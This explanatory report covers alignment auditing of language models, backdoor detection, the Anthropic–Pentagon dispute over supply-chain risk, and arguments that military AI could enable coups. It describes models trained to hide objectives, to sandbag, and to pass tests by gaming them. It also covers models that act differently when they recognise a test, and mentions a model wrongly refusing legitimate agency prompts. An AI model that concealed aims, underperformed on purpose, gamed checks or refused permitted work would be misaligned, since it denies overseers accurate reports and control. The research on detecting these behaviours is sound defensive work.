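Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller models, with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. During training, a program called a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and such programs sometimes give high scores to the wrong things. A single aim explained all the target's habits. It did whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, and concealed that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditors had to name this aim as well as find the habits.

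*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the model's hidden aim. One technique that Marks and colleagues introduced was to make the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal information that it withholds in its own replies. Other techniques examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each word. A sparse autoencoder splits these numbers into components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

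Earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access", according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their evidence comes from a later version of the game, in which AI agents replaced the human auditors. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder built from the target's own training data, but failed with one built from data that lacked the revealing documents. The tool may therefore have worked largely as a way to search the training data.

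A military buyer may receive a model's weights without its training data. Even with the data, the buyer might find nothing, because the examples responsible for a hidden aim could be extremely rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the task with AI auditors that had no access to the training data (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic, 2026). Auditors with a new tool that turns the model's activations into English found the aim 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without that tool, they found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

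### Larger models and false alarms

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they report that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The result shows that an audit can catch saboteurs that have not been trained to conceal their aim. An earlier AI auditor uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

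Sheshadri and colleagues built harder targets: 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, trained not to confess. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
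|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that fed the model many pieces of text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that made the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The "honesty" tool made the results worse because the models' answers often included false admissions of faults, and the auditor wasted time on these. Other tools for looking inside the models helped with some targets, but none matched the best methods of questioning. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target, which a buyer would not know. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

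Sometimes the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the right clue but missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is small by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

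The auditor in AuditBench knew that every model had a planted behaviour, but a buyer also needs to know how often an audit flags a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of this, based on "sandbagging", which means doing worse on a test than one can. Three or four people prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers and three harmless. A second team of similar size had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger, so it classified only one model correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

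Both sandbaggers performed at their full ability after the auditors trained them on one correct answer to a test question. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An army could still use this method on a model it suspects of underperforming, even if it could not confirm the suspicion. The method would do little against a hidden loyalty unless the army knew which situations the loyalty affects, because training on other tasks did not restore the sandbaggers' performance.

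False alarms matter most when disloyal models are rare. Suppose one model in 100 is disloyal, and an audit flags 58 per cent of disloyal models and 10 per cent of sound ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 58 of the 100 disloyal ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about one in 18 flagged models would be disloyal, so a buyer who rejected every flagged model would mostly reject sound ones.

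A buyer also cannot use these games to work out the real chance of finding a hidden loyalty. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two collections of test models and found that one common tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept their general abilities. Experiments on models that have lost some of those abilities may therefore understate how well the tool works. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that experiments may also overstate the chance of finding a hidden aim, because an aim planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

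### Hidden triggers and test coverage

Audits are necessary because ordinary tests cannot reveal a behaviour whose trigger never comes up in them. Let *q* be the share of tests that present the trigger, and *r* the chance that the model misbehaves when it meets the trigger. By the sampling formula for warheads, the chance that *n* independent tests all look clean is

(1 − *qr*)^*n*

If one test in 1,000 happens to present the trigger and the model then always misbehaves, 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the misbehaviour. If the testers never present the trigger, *q* is zero and the formula gives 1^*n*, which is always 1, so the model is certain to pass any number of tests.

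Clean results of this kind should not reassure the buyer about a backdoor either. Suppose the buyer initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent. The model would pass these tests with or without the backdoor, so the chance is still 1 per cent afterwards. The tests do give the buyer good reason to expect fewer ordinary faults.

Testers trying to guess a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would face 10^20 possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A trigger can also be a topic or a turn in a conversation, and nobody can list all the possible topics and turns.

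In almost every test, a model could behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool for turning activations into text to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They found such signs on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations they sampled. The measure is rough, and it does not show that Claude behaved disloyally when it saw no sign of a test, but a model that was disloyal only at those times would pass any test it recognised.

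Behaviour can also depend on a condition that nobody planted, such as the stated purpose of a task. Suppose a model did worse work, without reporting it, whenever someone presented a coding task as safety research. A tester who presented the task only that way would see a low score and have no reason to suspect that the model could do better.

Comparing cases that differ in only one detail can expose such a pattern. So and Imas found the bias towards a model's supervisor this way. An army could give a model the same job on behalf of different commanders or for different purposes, but someone would still have to think of varying the detail that matters.

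### TrojAI's search for planted triggers

A program that inspects the model itself can look for a backdoor before its trigger appears. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop such detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Research teams wrote programs that examined a trained model and estimated the probability that it contained a trojan, another name for a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran these programs on models the teams had never seen, some with trojans and some without. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models and malware detectors. IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy AI from suppliers who do not show them the training data.

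The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had clean and trojaned examples to compare. In large models, the traces of a trojan were lost among the other weights.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to find the trigger. For an image classifier, a program searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong label to many different pictures. If adding a certain patch makes the model label every animal a "bullfrog", the patch may be the trigger. The search takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models.

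The evaluators scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the lowest score was about 0.5. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers had made little difference. Twelve models are a small sample, but the drop shows that a detector with a perfect score on one set of trojans may do worse on another.

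Teams often tuned a detector so closely to one round of the programme that it did poorly on different models. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the advantage varied on unfamiliar data.

Even a successful reconstruction can be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers that programs had reconstructed from an image classifier, choosing each from a list of eight options. With one TrojAI team's method, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish, but only 5 per cent recognised a wood-grain texture, fewer than expected by chance.

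Finding a trigger also does not prove that someone planted it. Some clean models had "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. These caused false alarms, and an enemy could exploit them just as an attacker could exploit an accidental bug in Huawei's software. When the teams found a planted trojan, they could weaken it but could not be certain they had removed it.

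Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The programme did not evaluate larger leading models, such as those with more than seven billion weights. EdgeRunner, the model built to run on soldiers' own devices, has about 20 billion weights.

### Interpretability as evidence

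Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A good interpretability experiment makes a prediction that can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from earlier Anthropic research. Researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a component that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had been wrong about the component, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

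This kind of work takes a great deal of effort for every question. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, a natural language autoencoder, is much easier to apply. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The score is

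1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activation has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a high score does not make the text true. Suppose the text describes an activation that occurs on words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. If so, the text could score just as well if the claim about bad news were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

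Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the texts are connected to what the model does. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show that the activation affects the output, but argue that they do not settle whether the activation represents a belief, an instruction or just a tendency to produce certain words.

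An activation related to a president could be part of a plan to help the president or part of a news summary, so it isn't enough on its own to show a hidden loyalty. In a test model, researchers can check their explanation of the activation against the aim they planted, but someone who buys a model from a supplier has no known aim to check against.

The tool's texts sometimes include details that were never in the conversation. Results also depend on which part of the network the tool reads. In the repeat of Anthropic's auditing game, texts from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while texts from two-thirds of the way through did not. The tool also writes hundreds of word fragments for each activation, so running it on everything a busy model processes would take too much computation.

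Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the texts and tries to confirm them by other means. This worked when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and researchers then found faulty training data that paired English questions with answers in other languages. In late 2026 an inspector could use interpretability this way to find leads, but no method could certify that a large model had no hidden aim.

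### Four defences compared

Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences against tampering into secure development, data checks, model audits and monitoring in use, and consider all four underdeveloped.

Secure development means restricting who can change the data and weights, requiring several people to approve each change, and keeping records that nobody can alter without being detected. It can stop an attack without anyone having to recognise a backdoor. But it protects poorly against the people in charge, who can often override security controls. This is a serious weakness if the concern is a loyalty that would help a leader or company executive carry out a coup.

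Data checks look for poisoned examples before or after training. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside questioning rarely exposed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data did. But in a very large dataset, even a small error rate matters. If an attacker had planted 250,000 documents, a filter that caught 99.9 per cent of them would still miss 250, which was enough to corrupt the models in Anthropic's poisoning experiment. A stricter filter also discards more good data. Wrongly removing 1 per cent of a ten-trillion-word dataset would lose 100 billion words.

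A buyer who has the weights can audit a model without the supplier's help. Banerjee and Aarne expect looking inside a model to reveal backdoors that questioning misses, but in AuditBench the best questioning tools did better. Both can be true, because several of the AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Questioning is much less likely to expose a backdoor that appears only after a rare trigger.

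Operators who monitor a model in use assume that it may be disloyal. They record what it does, limit what it can do and block suspicious actions. They are still watching when the trigger appears, which may be months after the last audit. Monitoring suits a model that drafts reports, which a person can check before acting on them, much better than it suits a weapon out of radio contact. Monitors may also find it hard to notice when the model fails to act, for example when it doesn't attack an enemy tank that carries a secret marker.

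Using all four would help most if they failed for different reasons. If each independently missed half of all attacks, only one in 16 would get past them all. But an insider who can poison the data may also be able to weaken the filter and choose what the auditors see. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work. If one model ignored the marked tank and another reported it, an officer would have reason to investigate. The comparison would fail if both developers had trained on the same poisoned public data.

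## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a military trust its supplier?

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that Anthropic was a risk to national security. Pentagon staff were using the company's model, Claude, on classified networks at the time. The next day the Pentagon began a war in which Claude helped to sort targets. Officials argued that Anthropic could switch the model off or alter it, and that a company which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms might do so. They had not found a backdoor in Claude. Two courts examined these events and reached opposite results.

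### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept about this period. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

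The two limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, and the Pentagon insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

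Michael feared that the military would have to ask a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael cited nothing the company had done to stop it.

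On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to either exclude it as a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

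The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Michael wrote the justification for it afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. On 4 March, the day the formal notice reached Anthropic, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the written determination behind the notice only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

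### Switching off, altering and retraining

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A supplier could do this by switching off a model in use, changing it remotely, or training the next version to behave differently. Each method would require a different kind of access, and the evidence for each is different.

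A supplier can switch off a model from outside only if it controls the computers the model runs on or can send them commands. Anthropic said it could do neither on the Pentagon's classified systems. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business, testified that once the company had handed a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model. The government offered no evidence to contradict him.

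Ramasamy also testified about remote changes. He explained that Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one entirely, rather than patching it. Michael had warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but the weights of a model in use stay the same until someone replaces them. Its answers may still become less useful if the work changes, but Anthropic would not be the cause.

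Anthropic can shape the next version of Claude, because it chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. It could train that version to refuse certain military tasks or do them badly. The government shifted its case towards this risk within weeks. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin took the change as a sign that officials had decided first and looked for reasons later. Michael may simply have learned how the system worked and kept the part of his argument that still held, though he could have asked Anthropic about it during the three months he had been negotiating with the company.

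Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could test each new version. Before anyone uses a new Claude on these systems, the cloud companies and the Pentagon give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. These tests should easily expose a model that has become more restrictive. A few hundred lawful requests of one kind would probably reveal a refusal rate of one in 100.

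The tests would be nearly useless if Anthropic had tied the refusal to a rare trigger, such as the name of a particular country together with a particular type of missile. Auditing experiments, including Anthropic's own, show that planted behaviour of this kind is hard to find. The company's reply therefore answers the fear of new restrictions well but is weak against the fear of secret sabotage. The same reply would be just as weak from any other AI company, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

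The closest recorded case to an unwanted restriction came in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nobody had meant any harm, but a military unit that met the same problem during an attack might not have time to wait for a fix.

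### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, each with its own definition of a supply chain risk.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | The list also includes "manipulate" |
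| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, not about a company that openly refuses a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped important steps. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating the contract. The law also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters to the committees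 mentioned none.

Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government in public. She cited the officials' own words as evidence, including Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude.

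The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

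In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might well be noble, but held that the company manipulates how Claude works and that this could deny the Pentagon some uses of it.

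The difference in wording explains why the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found that he was responding to its refusal of a term the Pentagon considered essential. The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's demand in the same public statement, the day before the exclusion. Hegseth's posts support Lin's account, but Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without the Pentagon objecting, which gives some support to the majority's.

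### "Trapped in amber"

Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Katsas had already told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch, because the model would still be unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

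A copy of Claude from March 2026 would keep working indefinitely, but it would soon be worse than the models available to other armies. The Pentagon therefore has to keep installing new versions, and each time it relies again on choices the supplier made in training. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Her point is a sound description of how a military comes to depend on its AI supplier, and Anthropic's testimony about models already in use does not rebut it.

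The same description also fits every other AI supplier. They all train new versions of their models and decide what those models will refuse to do. If training a model counts as manipulating it, the definition seems to cover the whole industry, and the Secretary may choose which companies to exclude. Anthropic complained in its petition for a rehearing that this would give him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

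Katsas also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's order records no case of Claude doing this in military use. Anthropic stated that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this.

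Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means acts intended to subvert and deceive. A contractor that honestly states its restrictions and openly enforces them does neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, points out that the Pentagon more often applies the label to companies it suspects of links with hostile governments.

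Henderson's distinction matters to buyers as well as lawyers. An army that knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy another product, but it may discover a hidden restriction only in battle. Even an open restriction can do damage if the army has built its planning around one model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

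That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was free to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government answered that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of products that contractors sell to the Pentagon. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors too, and that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break without studying every contractor's use of Claude.

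On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

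### What a missile supplier can withhold

Militaries already depend on suppliers that could withdraw their support. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States cut off spare parts. Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for more than four decades with smuggled and home-made parts, but many stood idle. Software gives a supplier similar power. If a company withheld a software fix like the one Patriot missile batteries needed in the Gulf War, every battery would still have the fault.

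Weapons suppliers also restrict how their products are used. Until November 2024 the United States did not let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. But a government accountable to voters set that limit, and Amodei is not accountable to them. Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" should not direct the armed forces therefore has some force, although Anthropic was refusing to sell certain uses of its product and did not claim to command anyone.

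If Ramasamy's testimony is right, a model on a classified network works without its developer's consent, just as a missile in a bunker does. In this respect Claude was more like a stored Javelin than a chatbot accessed over the internet. New versions are harder to check for a model than for a missile, because engineers can read the changes in a missile's source code but not in a model's weights. Unlike a Javelin, a new model may also refuse a task because its developer trained it to.

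Lin did not think AI was unusual in this respect. She wrote that many companies that sell information technology to the Pentagon could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The Pentagon relies on contracts, clearances and the prospect of prosecution, as well as tests, rather than treating all these companies as saboteurs.

A military can also reduce a supplier's power by having others ready. Switching missiles can take years because someone has to build the factory, but switching AI models can take weeks if the surrounding software accepts either one. Staff then have to repeat the tests. The Pentagon now has eight AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks, up from one, so it can turn to another if one withholds a new version or adds a restriction. Having more suppliers helps much less against hidden tampering, because staff who do not know that a model is sabotaged have no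 reason to replace it.

### Evidence that could have settled the question

Officials could have found out within days whether Anthropic had remote control of Claude. They could have disconnected a copy of the classified system from all outside networks and checked that Claude still worked, listed every account with the right to change the system, and compared the hash of the weights in use with the hash recorded at delivery. They would also have had to check the filters and standing instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same.

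The inspection would have had to cover the cloud company and any contractor that ran the system, since whoever operates the computers can turn them off. Anthropic has a much stronger case than the Pentagon on whether Anthropic itself could disable Claude or use a backdoor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain, even in general terms, how Anthropic could do either. Ramasamy was not a neutral witness, but the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and were in the best position to prove him wrong.

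Evidence about the next version is harder to get. The Pentagon could have asked to place cleared staff inside the company, as Britain did at Huawei. It could have run a private set of tests, including requests close to Anthropic's two limits, on every new version. The contract could have required Anthropic to disclose any new restriction and let the Pentagon keep the old version for a year. With these measures, the Pentagon would probably have noticed if Claude became stricter. The measures would also have made sabotage riskier, though still possible, because more people would have had to take part or ignore it.

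Testing a model cannot show how its developers will act in a future dispute. The Pentagon had only the kind of evidence people use to judge one another. Most of it favoured Anthropic, which had stated its limits openly for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude Gov. Officials also behaved as if they trusted the company more than they claimed. Michael was still trying to agree a contract with Anthropic two days after he called the company an unacceptable threat. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

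The Pentagon could point out that Anthropic itself said dropping the two limits would betray the purpose its founders created it for, and that the company trains its models to follow values it chooses. A military planner could reasonably worry that people with such convictions would one day build them into a model without announcing it. This justifies close inspection or buying elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that the company is likely to commit sabotage.

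The Pentagon has the same difficulty with the suppliers that accepted its terms. Their promise to allow any lawful use is only a contract clause, as Anthropic's limits were, and nobody can tell by inspecting a model's weights whether the supplier trained it to comply.

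## The argument that military AI could make a coup possible

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about whether an army can trust the company that makes its AI. A country also has to trust whoever gives that AI its orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 study for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

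Davidson and his co-authors assume future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers. They thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They call the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but do not quantify it.

### Why plotters need soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a state by force today needs people to carry the weapons, guard the buildings and pass on the orders. Any of them may refuse or report the plot. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that everyone would go along with the plot would be about 0.6 per cent with 100 people and 77 per cent with five. A plotter could therefore gain a great deal by replacing most of the people with machines.

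A coup can take only a few soldiers. Forethought cites 150 who overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These groups could not have beaten their countries' armies. They succeeded because the other troops stayed out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed, sympathy, confusion or inertia. French troops did intervene after the Gabon coup of February 1964 and restored the president within two days.

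A coup could become possible before an army had replaced most of its soldiers with machines. A few hundred armed machines that obeyed one person might be enough if everyone else hesitated.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday home in Crimea. They sent about 4,000 soldiers and more than 300 tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called on people to resist. That evening a battalion officer, Major Sergei Yevdokimov, moved several tanks to defend the building.

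The plotters planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August with KGB commandos and paratroopers. Officers in the commando unit balked, and several generals stalled or sided with Yeltsin. The assault did not take place, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next day.

The officers' refusal mattered, but it is hard to say how much. Their later accounts tend to flatter them, and participants disagree about whether anyone gave the commandos a firm order. The plotters were also reluctant to cause a massacre. With autonomous forces, the plotters would not have needed the commandos' consent, but one of the plotters would still have had to give the order.

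Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains such failures differently, drawing on interviews about coup attempts in Ghana and data from hundreds of attempts worldwide. He argues that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination among officers. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize the radio station to make their success look inevitable. The Moscow plotters did a poor job of creating that impression, as their leader's hands shook at a televised press conference and the evening news on state television showed Yeltsin on his tank.

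If Singh is right, refusal depends less on conscience than Forethought suggests, and the 5 per cent calculation rests on a false assumption that officers decide independently. An officer who would refuse when the outcome is uncertain may obey once the others have.

Autonomous forces would help a coup plotter because they would obey him without waiting to see which side was winning. Suppose ten brigades are stationed around a capital, and their commanders will all back a coup if they expect at least six brigades to support it. If people command all ten, the plotter has to convince them that six will join. If four of the brigades are machines that everyone knows will obey him, he only has to convince the human commanders that two more will join.

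A president who set up a robot force that answered only to him might also lead his commanders to act before he does. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that armed forces outside the regular army make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating such a force can provoke the army into attempting one.

### Machines that obey the wrong person

In the simplest of the study's four military routes to a coup, which requires no deception, the army openly buys machines whose command structure favours one person, and that person orders a coup.

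A ministry might buy 500 armed robots and require them to obey every authenticated order from the president. If the robots carried out all 3,000 such orders in testing, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the robots disobey fewer than one order in 1,000. If the president later ordered the robots to surround the parliament, they would almost certainly obey, and more thorough testing would only have made the president more confident that they would.

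Alignment means getting AI to do what the people in charge of it intend, so solving it would not stop those people from using AI to stage a coup. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic".

To guard against this route, reviewers would have to examine the requirement before anyone tested the robots against it. They would need to establish who may give which orders, which orders the robots must refuse, and who can change those rules later. Testers could then check the refusals as they would any other behaviour.

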